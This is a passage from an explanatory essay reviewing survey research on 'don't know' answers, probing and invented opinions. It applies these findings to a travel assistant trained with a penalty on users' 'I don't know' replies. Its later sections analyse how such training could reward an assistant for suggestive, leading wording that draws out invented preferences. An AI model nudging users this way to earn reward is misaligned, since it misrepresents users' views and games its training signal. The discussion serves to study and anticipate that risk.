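The expectation about consistency follows from the idea that people without opinions answer at random, as the political scientist Philip Converse assumed in his early work on repeated interviews. Random answers are also unrelated to anything else about the person, and they pull the overall result toward an even split.

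The row on who takes the option helps least in choosing between the views, because people who know little about a subject also find questions about it hard. Education doesn't separate the views cleanly either. On the courts question in 1974, about a third of both the least and the most educated respondents said "don't know" when offered the option. Some educated people may have had a stricter idea of what counts as enough information.

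The courts experiment supports the satisficing view about the balance of opinion. When the General Social Survey repeated it in 1982, 3.8% of people said "don't know" to the plain version and 14.4% did when offered a no-opinion option, but the split among those who took a side was again almost identical. The link between education and opinion didn't differ significantly between versions in either year. But education had almost no connection with opinions about the courts, so there was little link for random answers to weaken.

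### The case for leaving the option out

The most influential evidence comes from *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, in which Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. One survey was a 1989 American National Election Studies panel, in which interviewers questioned the same people more than once. When its question about party identification included a no-opinion option, 12.5% of respondents chose it, compared with 1.0% who gave a no-opinion reply when the option was missing.

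At least some of the 12.5% had probably avoided a question about party identification that they could have answered. American adults hear about Democrats and Republicans constantly, and anyone who supports neither can say that they are independent. The researchers also used the panel to check whether removing the option made people's answers less consistent between interviews, and they found no significant loss.

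Another test asked people to vote on a programme to prevent oil spills, which would cost their household money. The researchers varied the price from person to person. A higher price should reduce support among people who mean their votes, but not among people who vote at random. So if removing the no-opinion option had added many random votes, the price should have had less effect in the half of the sample without that option, but it did not. This test complements the panel because people could not produce this result by remembering their earlier answers.

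However, a voter can respond to price without having had an opinion beforehand. Someone who had never thought about oil spills might find ten dollars reasonable and a hundred too much, and vote accordingly. That would be a constructed preference, and a fairly sensible one. The test is evidence against random voting, but it doesn't show whether voters already had an opinion or formed one on the spot.

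In the oil-spill study, some people voted aloud and others in secret, and more of the secret voters took the no-opinion option. Krosnick and colleagues see this as satisficing, since people have less reason to make an effort when no one will hear their answer. But the non-attitude view explains it just as well. People with no opinion may be embarrassed to admit it to an interviewer but not on a secret ballot, in which case the spoken votes contain more invented opinions.

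People were also more likely to choose the no-opinion option later in the interview. This is harder to explain without satisficing, because people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions. Those who reported putting little effort into their answers were also more likely to choose it, though the cause could run either way. People with nothing to recall about a subject may finish quickly and later accurately report that they didn't try very hard.

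### How much damage random answers would have done

Krosnick and colleagues simulated how much consistency between interviews would fall if the non-attitude view were correct, because a finding of no significant difference means little if the expected difference is tiny. When they replaced each no-opinion reply from people who had the option with a random answer, their measure of consistency fell by about 0.11. The actual difference between people with and without the option was 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

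This is good evidence that most floaters in these surveys were not guessing. If consistency falls roughly in proportion to the number of random answers, it should drop by 0.03 when about a quarter of the converted answers are random. The data are also compatible with none of them being random, but don't prove it.

The simulation also doesn't cover stable answers that don't reflect an opinion. Someone who agrees with every statement will give the same answers next month, and so will someone who always picks the first option, as long as the order stays the same. Floaters who answer in these ways, or who remember their first answer, would pass the test without having had an opinion beforehand.

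*No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability* (1993) also examined consistency, using two telephone surveys in Akron, Ohio. It compared questions with and without a no-opinion filter, which screens out people without an opinion, and found no gain in reliability, the degree to which answers are free from random error, when the filter was used.

These results changed how organizations write surveys. The General Social Survey, for example, now leaves "don't know" out of the attitude questions that people fill in themselves, and lets them skip any question. This approach relies on people without an opinion choosing to skip.

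### The same experiment online

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, found that people almost never do. They recruited 4,810 American adults from Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half could choose "don't know". Elkjær and Wlezien told everyone at the start that they could skip any question.

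Without a "don't know" option, people skipped 10 questions out of 19,240. With it, they chose "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%). In a large collection of older American polls, most of them by telephone, around 4% of people typically volunteered a "don't know". An online form with two buttons seems to discourage no-opinion replies much more than an interviewer does, even when people can skip the question. An assistant that offers two neighbourhoods as buttons may have the same effect without explicitly pressuring the user.

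The share of floaters varied by subject. About 6% chose "don't know" on the minimum wage, compared with 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the federal estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die. A majority wanted to abolish the estate tax when the survey didn't offer "don't know", but that was the most common answer when it did.

Elkjær and Wlezien also asked people how sure they were of each answer. People who took a side despite having a no-opinion option were more confident than people who weren't offered one, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. The gap was 0.07 standard deviations on the minimum wage and 0.6 on the estate tax. On the estate tax, average confidence was 3.0 without the option and 3.39 with it, on a scale where 2 means "not very sure", 3 "fairly sure" and 4 "extremely sure".

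Based on these figures, the 38.5% who floated had an average confidence of roughly 2.4, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure", if the option didn't change anyone else's confidence. That is low, but higher than one would expect from people who knew they were guessing.

Elkjær and Wlezien count the confidence gap as evidence against satisficing theory because, in their view, the theory gives no obvious reason to expect one. This seems too strong. In Krosnick's account, a question is easier for people who already have an opinion, so people with weak opinions should satisfice more than people with strong ones. They should also be less sure of their answers when they have to give them. The gap shows that floaters' opinions are weaker on average, but it doesn't show how many floaters have no opinion at all.

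Asking people how sure they are is also a poor way to detect non-attitudes. On the estate tax question, 79% of those who took a side said they were fairly or extremely sure, even though well over a third of people would have preferred not to take a side.

Near the end of the survey, Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three of the questions with the formats swapped, so people who'd had a "don't know" option lost it. One person who had first answered "don't know" to the estate tax question wrote to complain about it. "I had no idea at all what to answer on that one," they wrote, and asked the researchers to treat their second answer as forced and invalid. This is only one person's account of replacing a "don't know" with an answer.

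### How many floaters were guessing

On average, offering a no-opinion option made little difference to the balance of opinion. Across the eight issues, support among people who took a side was about 1 percentage point further from an even split when they had the option, a shift that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The largest shift on a single issue was 3 points, on vaccine mandates.

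A small shift can still hide quite a lot of guessing, as some algebra shows. Let B be the share who support a policy among people who take a side despite having the option, f the share of the sample who float, and q the share of floaters who answer at random. Suppose the other floaters have the same range of opinions as everyone else. Without the option, measured support is then:

B − fq(B − 0.5)

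In this survey, B averaged about 0.69 and f was 0.15. If every floater had guessed, removing the option would have lowered support by 2.9 points. Support fell by about 1 point, so about a third of floaters appear to have guessed. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate 37% under the same assumptions. By their estimate, the other 63% had a preference and would have used "don't know" to avoid the effort of giving it.

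This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a 1-point shift that could have arisen by chance. By the same calculation, the data fit anything from no floaters guessing to about three-quarters of them guessing. But the estimate is close to the quarter implied by the 1989 panel, which was a different kind of survey and used a different measure. Neither estimate supports the view that most floaters are guessing, though both allow for a substantial minority who are.

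There is also a large difference between more and less informed people behind the average. Elkjær and Wlezien asked five factual questions about politics and compared the 18% of the sample who got at most one right with the 36% who got at least four. They estimate that 73% of the less informed floaters answered at random, compared with 4% of the well-informed ones. Less informed people were also about twice as likely to float (22.5% against 10.7%). Multiplying these figures suggests that, without a no-opinion option, about one answer in six from the less informed group was random, compared with fewer than one in 200 from the well informed.

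Offering a no-opinion option raised support for the 2021 infrastructure bill by 5.6 points among the less informed and had almost no effect on the well informed. For the court decision that had legalized abortion, it raised support among the less informed by 7.2 points. In both cases, including the option reversed which group seemed more supportive. A researcher who left it out would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how political knowledge relates to opinion, much as the non-attitude view predicts.

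The biggest shift was on the estate tax. Less informed people split almost evenly on whether to keep it when they had to take a side, but only 39% of those who took a side with the no-opinion option available wanted to keep it. Guessing alone could not produce this 10-point difference. In this group, 56% floated, and if all of them had picked a side at random, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to only about 45%. Some of the difference must come from chance or from floaters who leaned toward keeping the tax. On three of the eight issues, the expected shift among less informed people did not appear. The general pattern is more convincing than the size of any one effect.

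### Empty answers that aren't random

Experiments by Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, suggest that many people without an opinion do not answer at random, although all these estimates are based on the assumption that they do. Pew asked online panels in the United States and Australia how much confidence they had in various foreign leaders, and let half the respondents say that they had never heard of the person.

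Without a no-opinion option, 34% of Americans said they had some confidence in Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and 42% said not too much. When the option was offered, these shares fell by 14 and 17 points, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all barely changed. If people who had never heard of Modi had chosen at random among the four answers, many would have picked one of the strong ones. They chose the mild answers instead, presumably because these seemed safer.

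The same thing happened when Pew asked Australians to compare Chinese universities with those in other wealthy countries. Adding a "not sure" option cut the share who rated them average from 47% to 33%, with few notable changes elsewhere. The results don't show whether someone who answered "average" knows the universities or has never thought about them.

This weakens any estimate of guessing based only on a shift toward 50–50. If people without an opinion choose whichever answer sounds reasonable, and most informed people choose the same one, the split between answers doesn't change and the floaters appear to have had opinions all along. The 37% estimate could therefore be too low. It could also be too high if floaters with real but weak opinions are more evenly divided than everyone else.

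It also suggests that an assistant should be careful with mild answers. A user who says she would "quite like" the old quarter may mean it or may be giving the least risky reply. Strong answers seem less likely to come from people who would rather have said "don't know".

### When "don't know" is an accurate answer

Researchers have also asked whether people who say "don't know" really don't know. *Using “Don’t Know” Responses in a Survey of Oncologists Regarding Medicinal Cannabis* (Bolcic-Jankovic, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) analysed replies from 237 American cancer doctors. In early interviews, several doctors had said they lacked the knowledge or experience to answer some draft questions, so the researchers added an "I don't know" option to 6 of the 27 items.

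Doctors who said they knew too little about cannabis to recommend it gave a median of 7 "don't know" replies, compared with 2 among those who felt they knew enough. The question about how often cannabis benefits children drew the most "don't know" replies, and they came from doctors who treated only adults. People just trying to finish quickly would have had no reason to single out that question. The respondents were highly educated, were answering about their own field, and had each received 50 dollars, so they probably had more ability and motivation than most people who take surveys.

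The researchers did not randomize the option, so they couldn't see how the same doctors would have answered without it. They also couldn't rule out that some doctors chose it to save effort and later said they lacked knowledge. But the replies fit the doctors' experience well enough that discarding them, or pressing the doctors for a different answer, would have lost information.

Two of the questions also offered both "no preference" and "I don't know", so a doctor who considered smoking and vaporizing equally suitable could choose the first without appearing ignorant.

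Research on factual questions generally supports taking "don't know" at face value. Elkjær and Wlezien cite several studies, including work by Luskin and Bullock and by Jessee, which found that these replies mostly reflect missing knowledge. A researcher commenting on an article in The Argument, an online magazine, reports the same result for men and women, except that some women who said "don't know" to political questions did know the answer. The researcher and a co-author found no such hidden knowledge among men. The researcher takes no position on whether these findings extend to questions about attitudes.

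Offering a no-opinion option may still matter for attitudes. The magazine's pollster writes in *What women "don't know"* that women chose the option considerably more often than men on every subject except those relating to their children. Pew also found that women, people without a college degree and the youngest adults chose it more often. Leaving the option out might draw more real opinions from these groups if some of their members are more hesitant to state them, but it would produce more invented answers from those who have no opinion.

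Other "don't know" replies come from people who have thought about a subject and can't choose. Smith calls them ambivalent, and estimates from American election surveys of 1956 and 1960 that they account for a third to a half of no-opinion replies. An ambivalent person may see good reasons for both a quiet neighbourhood and a lively one, and choose differently on different days. Her answers would look like guesses in a retest, but an assistant that helped her compare the two might give her the help she needs.

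People also use "don't know" to hide opinions that they expect others to dislike. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky's research on this behavior, which covers subjects such as racial integration. Without that option, some of these people might state their real view. Others would presumably give the popular answer instead, so their converted answers would misstate an opinion they do hold.

### Which view holds, and for whom

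The satisficing view fits best on subjects that people have already thought about. Few people float on the minimum wage, those who take a side are confident, and offering a no-opinion option hardly changes the result. The well-informed floaters in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey also seem to have had preferences on almost every issue. For these people, leaving out the option mostly recovers opinions and gives researchers more answers.

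The evidence fits the non-attitude view better when people know little and the subject is obscure. In those cases, more people say "don't know" when the survey offers that option, and people are less sure of their answers when it doesn't. Elkjær and Wlezien therefore suggest leaving the option out on prominent issues and considering it on obscure ones, particularly when researchers want to compare groups that differ in knowledge.

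But an issue's prominence doesn't fully predict the size of the shift. Abortion is among the most prominent political issues in America, and 98% of those who took a side said they were fairly or extremely sure, yet it still produced one of the larger shifts among less informed people. A person can be unfamiliar with a subject that most of the country knows, or may know the subject but not the court case in the question.

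Suppose an assistant converts 20 no-opinion replies into stated preferences. If its users resemble the average floater in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, about 13 have a preference and 7 are guessing. If they resemble the less informed floaters, about 5 have a preference and 15 are guessing. These splits are close to those of the two assistants in the earlier example, whose rewards were equal, except that here the users differ instead of the wording.

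Political surveys are an imperfect guide to travel or shopping. People may try harder to answer questions about their hotel than about the estate tax, because their answers affect where they stay. They may also be able to form a useful preference about a hotel in a minute or two, which is difficult with tax policy. But the same person can be well informed about one part of a request and not another. The Lisbon traveller knows her budget, so if she avoids that question, she probably has an answer. On neighbourhoods, she is in much the same position as the people who had never heard of Modi.

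## Survey experiments that press people after a "don't know"

When researchers leave out a no-opinion option, they can't tell which respondents would have chosen it. If interviewers instead probe, asking again after a "don't know", researchers can identify who then gave an answer and examine those answers. An assistant that follows up on "I don't know" is doing much the same thing.

A neutral probe, such as Gallup's "Just your best guess is fine", doesn't hint at an answer, while a leading one does. If the Lisbon traveller doesn't know where she wants to stay, "Which sort of area comes closest to what you'd like?" is neutral, and "You'd want the old quarter, then?" is leading.

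*Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of follow-up question while testing draft questions for a health survey. After each answer, the interviewer checked how the person had understood the question. One draft question was about judging people by their own actions and not their relatives'. Interviewers asked one random group, "who were you picturing doing the judging?" They asked the other group whether they had thought primarily of strangers, a reading the researchers considered unlikely.

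Across the questionnaire, people who got leading probes accepted the unlikely reading 45% of the time, while those who got open probes came up with it 23% of the time, usually alongside another reading. Recognizing an idea is easier than recalling it, so some of the extra agreement may have been accurate. But people without a bachelor's degree agreed with 53% of the leading probes and graduates with 31%, a gap that didn't appear with open probes. The study analysed only 67 interviews, and the probes followed ordinary answers instead of "don't know" replies. Even so, it suggests that an assistant that asks leading questions will draw more false agreement from some people than from others.

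### A neutral probe with a control group

*The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse* (Kuha, Butt and colleagues, 2017) reports the most careful test of a neutral probe. In 2013, interviewers asked 4,470 people in Bulgaria, Hungary and Portugal eight questions about welfare. Three asked for estimates, such as how many of every 100 working-age people were unemployed. The other five asked how much people agreed with statements such as "Employees often pretend they are sick in order to stay at home."

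The questions had no explicit no-opinion option, but people could still say "don't know". For a random quarter of the sample, the interviewer accepted this answer. If anyone else said "don't know", the interviewer told them that their views were of interest, asked for "the answer that comes closest to what you think" and repeated the question. After a second "don't know", the interviewer moved on.

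In the probing group, 21.5% of people needed at least one probe, and about half of the initial "don't know" replies turned into answers. People did not seem to learn from being probed to answer later questions straight away, since they gave immediate answers about as often as the control group did.

The 690 or so converted answers looked different from the rest. On all five agree–disagree questions, the most common answer after a probe was "neither agree nor disagree". Perhaps people with moderate views are slower to commit, and the probe brought those views out. Kuha and colleagues call this a selection effect, because it concerns who needs a probe. Or perhaps people picked the middle option as an easy way to satisfy the interviewer. That would be a measurement effect, where an answer given after a probe reflects the person's views differently from one given straight away.

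Separating these explanations takes a set of related questions, because the same person may need a probe on one and not on another. Suppose a man strongly agrees, without a probe, that most unemployed people don't look for work and that many people get benefits they aren't entitled to. He then says "don't know" about employees faking illness and, after a probe, chooses the middle answer. His other answers don't suggest moderate views. If this happens often, selection is a poor explanation for the middle answers.

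Kuha and colleagues built this reasoning into a latent variable model, which infers something nobody can observe from several imperfect measures of it. Let η stand for a person's underlying view and Y for their answer to one question. For the estimates, the model is:

Y = τₕ + λₕη + e

The subscript h indicates how the interviewer got the answer. It is 1 if the person answered immediately and had not yet needed a probe, 2 if they answered immediately but had received one on an earlier question, and 3 if they answered after a probe on this question. τ is the general level of the answers, e is random error, and the loading, λ, is how much the answer changes when the underlying view changes. If probed answers measure views as well as unprobed ones, then τ, λ and the amount of error are the same for h = 1 and h = 3. If people respond to probes at random, λ₃ is zero.

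The agree–disagree questions have five ordered answers, so the model predicts the odds of answering at or below each point k on the scale:

log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = τₖₕ − λₕη

To account for selection, the model also divides people into ready responders, reluctant responders who usually answer if probed, and nonresponders who usually don't. A person's chance of being in each class can depend on their underlying view, or on their age, sex and education. If moderates need more probes, this part of the model accounts for it, and any remaining difference between λ₁ and λ₃ is a difference in how well the answers measure people's views.

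People who thought need was widespread were more likely to be nonresponders on the estimate questions, and differences in education largely explained this. Probed estimates were not random, but they contained less information than unprobed ones. The loading fell from 2.34 to 1.62 for unemployment, from 1.54 to 1.15 for long-term sickness, and from 1.98 to 1.17 for people who can't afford necessities. Combined with the model's error estimates, these loadings give the share of variation in answers that reflects the underlying view among people of the same age, sex and education. That share fell from 62% to 34% for unemployment, from 30% to 21% for sickness, and from 42% to 21% for necessities. The change for unemployment was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

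The results for the agree–disagree questions were worse. The table compares answers given after a probe with immediate answers from people who had not been probed. It gives the chance of a middle answer for someone with the same underlying views in both cases.

| Statement | Chance of a middle answer: unprobed | Probed | Loading: unprobed | Probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most unemployed people don't try to find work | 30% | 58% | 1.79 | 0.19* |
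| Employees often fake illness | 35% | 55% | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| Many people get benefits they aren't entitled to | 18% | 36% | 0.82 and 0.91 | 1.05 and 0.76* |
| Many poor people get less than they're entitled to | 11% | 52% | 1.95 | −0.92* |
| Benefits are too low for people in real need | 5% | 53% | 1.86 | −1.93* |

An asterisk marks a probed loading that does not differ significantly from zero. The third statement has two loadings because it measures two views, one about abuse of the system and one about whether benefits are sufficient.

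Selection does not explain these results, since people's views were not significantly related to whether they needed a probe. The conclusions also held in a version of the model that allowed people with middling views to be especially likely to need one. But each statement had only about 35 to 85 probed answers, so the negative loadings are probably noise. Together, the five sets of probed answers were still somewhat related to people's views.

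A weak loading doesn't prove that someone has no opinion, because a person may have a firm view about sick leave that doesn't fit their other views on welfare. The experiment also can't show that the probe made the answers worse, because people in the control group who said "don't know" never gave an answer for comparison. They might have had little to report however the interviewer asked. Either way, the converted answers were a poor guide to what people thought.

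Many of the middle answers may have come from people who had no opinion and saw the middle option as an acceptable way to say so, like the mild answers in Pew's experiments. Kuha and colleagues suspect that without a middle option, probing might force people to choose at random.

These results are less encouraging than the estimates from experiments with a no-opinion option, in which perhaps a quarter to a third of floaters were guessing. One likely reason is that the two methods get answers from different people. Around 20% of people typically float when a survey offers the option, while only 2–5% of Kuha and colleagues' control group didn't answer each agree–disagree question. People who say "don't know" without being offered it as an answer may be more likely to mean it. Users of a conversational assistant usually aren't offered it either.

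Kuha and colleagues recommend against probing on questions like theirs, but leave open whether it would work better for questions about income or behaviour. Their finding about attitudes held in each of the three countries separately, but their finding about estimates was statistically clear only in Portugal.

### Polite follow-ups on a screen

A web survey can also repeat a question after a "don't know". In *Emulating Interviewers in an Online Survey*, De Leeuw, Hox and Scherpenzeel (2011) randomly assigned members of a Dutch research panel to a web survey or a telephone interview. Both versions included six yes-or-no questions about whether scientists use embryos in various kinds of medical research. Some people, also chosen at random, had an explicit "don't know" option.

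Everyone who gave a no-opinion reply got the same friendly follow-up, either from the interviewer or in a pop-up window. They were thanked, told that a preference would be a big help, asked the question again, and asked whether they leaned towards yes, leaned towards no or really didn't know.

| | No-opinion replies per person, out of six: before | After | Reliability: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
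| Web, option offered | 1.32 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Telephone, option offered | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Web, no option | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Telephone, no option | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The follow-up probe removed about 60–70% of no-opinion replies in every group. Reliability hardly changed, so de Leeuw and colleagues conclude that probing does not produce more guessing. They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how consistently people answer a set of related questions and approaches 1 as random error disappears.

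The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers could calculate reliability only for people who had answered all six questions. In the web group with a "don't know" option, 475 people had done so before the follow-up and 892 after it, so just over half of the second group had never needed a probe. Their answers could hide a larger fall in reliability among those who had. Alpha would also rise if people who knew nothing about embryo research said yes to all six questions.

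Still, reliability would probably have fallen further if most of the converted answers had been random guesses. The result may differ from Kuha and colleagues' partly because the Dutch questions were about facts. In their study, too, probing did less damage to estimates than to attitudes. The Dutch follow-up also gave people an easy way to repeat that they didn't know, and about 39% of no-opinion replies remained in the web group with the option. An assistant that loses reward for each "I don't know" it receives would have an incentive to drop the wording that makes it easy to repeat that answer.

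De Leeuw, Hox and Boevé (2016) compared other designs in *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers*. They got the least missing data when they offered no "don't know" option, let people skip questions and followed each skip with a polite probe.

*The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses* (Ghassim, 2025) tested a similar prompt on 32,319 people in ten countries. A random half saw a pop-up if they tried to move on without answering, though they could still confirm and skip. Among people who had no "don't know" option, the prompt prevented 10% to 47% of skips, depending on the question.

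Ghassim checked the quality of the extra answers by asking where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. The share of correct answers didn't change significantly, and he concludes that prompting did no harm. But the prompt added less than one answer for every 100 people. Even if all the extra answers had been wrong, the share correct would have changed by less than a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance in samples of this size. The result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the extra answers. It also can't show whether people meant their prompted answers to the opinion questions, as Ghassim acknowledges.

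### Checking converted answers against the truth

Other research on factual questions suggests that many of the answers people give when pressed after a "don't know" are guesses. *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick, 2002) describes a study by Sanchez and Morchio (1992) of questions such as which party had the most members in the US House of Representatives. They compared two sets of interviews. Interviewers had probed "don't know" replies more often in one set, and the extra probing added right and wrong answers in about equal numbers, as guessing would.

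However, probing did not significantly weaken the link between people's knowledge scores and how closely they followed political news. Krosnick therefore counts the study as evidence that probing doesn't lower data quality, while Kuha and colleagues cite it for the concern that pressure leads people to answer hastily. Both readings can be right, because a few guesses can leave the overall relationship intact.

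Some people know more than they think. Krosnick also describes a 1929 study by Dunlap and colleagues, who gave people a true-or-false test twice, first telling them to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer and then telling them to guess. Each right answer added a point and each wrong one subtracted a point, so pure guessing should not have changed the average score, but scores rose the second time. But *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* found little such partial knowledge behind "don't know" replies about politics.

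Researchers can rarely check the opinions people report in surveys, but they can compare voting preferences with election results. Visser and colleagues, whose work Krosnick summarizes, studied Ohio polls in which interviewers asked undecided voters which candidate they leaned towards. Across a series of races, the polls predicted the results more accurately when the researchers counted these leanings than when they left the undecided voters out.

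This is some of the best evidence that a follow-up can recover preferences. It doesn't show that every leaning was real, because a few meaningful answers can improve a forecast even if the rest are guesses. Voters also have an unusually easy task, because they have probably heard of the candidates and know they will soon have to decide anyway.

### Gallup's probed and unprobed respondents

Gallup studied questions about personal facts and opinions in about 26,000 American interviews and 460 Norwegian ones in 2016. Interviewers recorded whether they had probed each answer. Gallup calls these studies experiments, but it did not withhold probes from a random group, so the results can't separate any effect of probing from differences between respondents who were probed and those who weren't.

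The factual questions show that answers given after a probe could easily differ from other answers just because different kinds of people need probing. In the American interviews, 36% of people who needed a probe said their health was excellent or very good, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Older people needed more probes and tend to be in worse health, so the answers given after a probe could be just as accurate as the rest. In Norway, interviewers had to probe 67% of people about their household income, which many people know but prefer to keep private. A follow-up on such a question may overcome reluctance without creating an opinion.

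Opinions differed too. Among Norwegians who needed a probe, 59% said it was a good time to find a job locally, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Probed Americans were slightly less likely than the others to approve of President Obama (48% compared with 51%), but 15% of them still didn't take a side. Among people who did take a side, 56% of the probed group approved, compared with 52% of the others. So the direction of the American difference depends on whether researchers include people who still didn't take a side.

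Some people who needed a probe already had an opinion. When interviewers asked Americans whether they agreed that they were watching their spending closely, they had to probe 41% of them, mainly because people said "yes" or "no" instead of "agree" or "disagree". Gallup concludes that probing includes people whom a survey would otherwise miss, but warns that they may be guessing or trying to please the interviewer. Gallup can't tell how often either happens because it had no random control group.

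### Interviewers who hear fewer "don't knows"

In *‘Don’t Know’ Responses to Survey Items on Trust in Police*, Callens and Loosveldt (2018) studied no-opinion replies to questions about the police and criminal courts in the 2010 European Social Survey. They found large differences between interviewers, and between countries, that respondents' demographic backgrounds did not explain. They suggest that better training could prevent many of the missing answers.

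Survey organizations also differ in how many no-opinion replies they record. Krosnick cites a comparison of Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center on questions that both asked at about the same time. Gallup generally recorded more of these replies, but the questions that drew many at one organization tended to draw many at the other, with a correlation of 0.67. Wording and subject seem to determine which questions people find hard to answer, while the organization's procedures affect how many people give no opinion.

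A low rate of "don't know" replies doesn't show whether an interviewer waited patiently or suggested an answer and wrote it down. Even trained interviewers sometimes suggest answers, particularly when a standard question doesn't get a usable reply. Ongena and Dijkstra (2010), in *Preventing mismatch answers in standardized survey interviews*, found that the most common problem in a telephone survey was an answer that didn't fit the required format, and that such answers were likely to prompt suggestive probing. If someone says "it depends" and the form has only "yes" and "no", the interviewer may be tempted to suggest one of the two. Van der Zouwen, Dijkstra and van de Bovenkamp (1984), in *Inadequate interacties en informatievertekening in interviews*, found a particularly high risk of suggestive questions when interviewers asked people to explain their choices.

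If a survey company paid interviewers for each substantive answer, it would reward those who suggest answers as much as those who are patient. These studies did not vary interviewers' pay, so they can't show how many would change their behaviour. They show that even without such an incentive, interviewers get different numbers of no-opinion replies and sometimes suggest answers, so a reward could favour habits that already exist. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) also links how "don't know" replies are handled to people's willingness to give opinions on invented subjects.

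### When training chooses the wording

A penalty like PPP's doesn't directly encourage an assistant to probe after a user says "I don't know", because asking again can't recover the lost reward and may bring a second penalty.

The assistant gets a higher reward if it words the first question so that the user never says "I don't know". Surveys have an equivalent, which Kuha and colleagues call a pre-emptive probe. The European Social Survey added "if you are not sure please give your best guess" to two of the estimate questions. Kuha and colleagues removed it for their experiment and warn that such wording could affect answers in much the same way as a follow-up. Because every respondent hears it, researchers can't tell who would otherwise have said "don't know".

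The incentive is different if developers penalize only the questions that remain unanswered at the end of a conversation. A successful follow-up then removes the penalty, which gives the assistant a reason to keep asking. Interviewers in these experiments had to stop after one probe, so the experiments didn't test a third or fourth attempt.

Training on enough conversations can also pick up differences between follow-ups that are too small for an interviewer to notice. An interviewer who hears 30 "don't know" replies in a month couldn't tell a follow-up that works 50% of the time from one that works 55%, because chance alone typically moves the result by about 9 points. With a million replies, chance moves it by about 0.05 points. Training could therefore favour slightly more suggestive wording. It could equally favour a clearer explanation of the options, if the score distinguished clear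 explanations from suggestive wording.

Different interviewers may nudge people towards different answers, so their mistakes may partly cancel out, whereas a single assistant can nudge everyone towards the same answer. In Kuha and colleagues' probing group, only 2.6% of all answers came from probing after a "don't know", so even poor ones had a limited effect on the totals. That share could be much higher for an assistant that asked mostly about unfamiliar subjects.

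Developers could adapt the latent variable model to check for this. They would ask travellers several related questions, for instance about noise, nightlife and crowds, and test whether converted answers fit the answers the same people gave without help. But if the assistant suggested somewhere quiet each time, its users' converted answers would agree with one another whether or not the users liked quiet places. The check needs answers that the assistant did not influence, so developers would have to keep neutral wording in a random share of conversations.

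## Invented issues and repeated questions

Removing a no-opinion option or adding a probe produces more answers, but researchers then have to infer whether those answers reflect existing opinions. They can avoid this problem by asking about an issue they invented. Nobody can already have a view on a law that never existed, so anyone who takes a side must have come up with the answer during the interview.

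George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they favoured repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. Smith reports that 33% of the sample took a side. When the survey let people say they had no opinion, at most 10% still took a side. The option therefore removed at least two-thirds of the invented opinions, but some people still made one up when they could easily have declined.

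Offering a "don't know" option typically removes about as many answers to questions about real issues as to questions about invented ones. But similar numbers of people can switch to "don't know" for different reasons, so those who switch on real issues may still have something in mind.

The share of people who give an opinion on invented or obscure issues varies widely between surveys. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that only 18% of respondents in Britain gave an opinion when the polling company YouGov asked them the title question. Schuman and Presser found that 26% to 31% of a national American sample had opinions on two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation. Gizmodo reports that about 70% of people gave an opinion on a fictitious Metallic Metals Act in 1947, but this figure is the least reliable here because Sam Gill, the reporter who invented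 the act, never said how he chose the respondents.

Earlier American research had found that less educated people were the most likely to answer questions about invented issues. In Britain, however, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious issues revisited* that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a policy that didn't exist, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. The effect of knowledge was weaker than that of interest. The effect of interest was larger when the survey asked about it before asking about the policy. Perhaps people who have just told an interviewer that they follow politics feel they ought to recognize the policy.

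Other British results suggest that confidence doesn't always reflect knowledge. In YouGov's survey, men were twice as likely as women to have an opinion on the act. UnHerd (2021) describes a study in which Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green asked people whether they had heard of new political parties, some of them fictitious, and found that paying close attention to politics didn't guarantee accurate answers. An assistant may face the same problem with a keen traveller who has read a lot about Lisbon and doesn't like to admit that she can't place a neighbourhood. She will answer its questions readily, so a penalty on "I don't know" won't reveal the gap in her knowledge.

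### Sincere answers to a misread question

People who give opinions on obscure or invented issues reasonably assume that the interviewer is asking about something real, so they work out what it probably is and say what they think of that. Schuman and Presser saw this with the Monetary Control Act, one of their two obscure laws. The act dealt with bank regulation, but many people seem to have supported it because they took it for a measure against inflation.

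Sturgis and Smith reach a similar conclusion. They argue that people look for the question's likely meaning and then answer according to their party loyalties and the political debates of the day, rather than by a "mental coin flip".

YouGov's experiment fits this explanation. With no further information, 9% of people wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act and 9% wanted to keep it, the even split that random answers would produce. YouGov told other groups that either some Conservative or some Labour politicians had called for repeal. The table shows how Labour voters answered.

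| What YouGov told people | Labour voters for repeal | Against repeal | Total giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about parties | 12% | 11% | 23% |
| Some Conservatives want repeal | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Some Labour politicians want repeal | 19% | 4% | 23% |

Jones warns that these groups are small, so the exact figures could be far off. Still, naming their own party moved Labour voters from an even split to almost five to one in favour of repeal, without increasing the number who answered.

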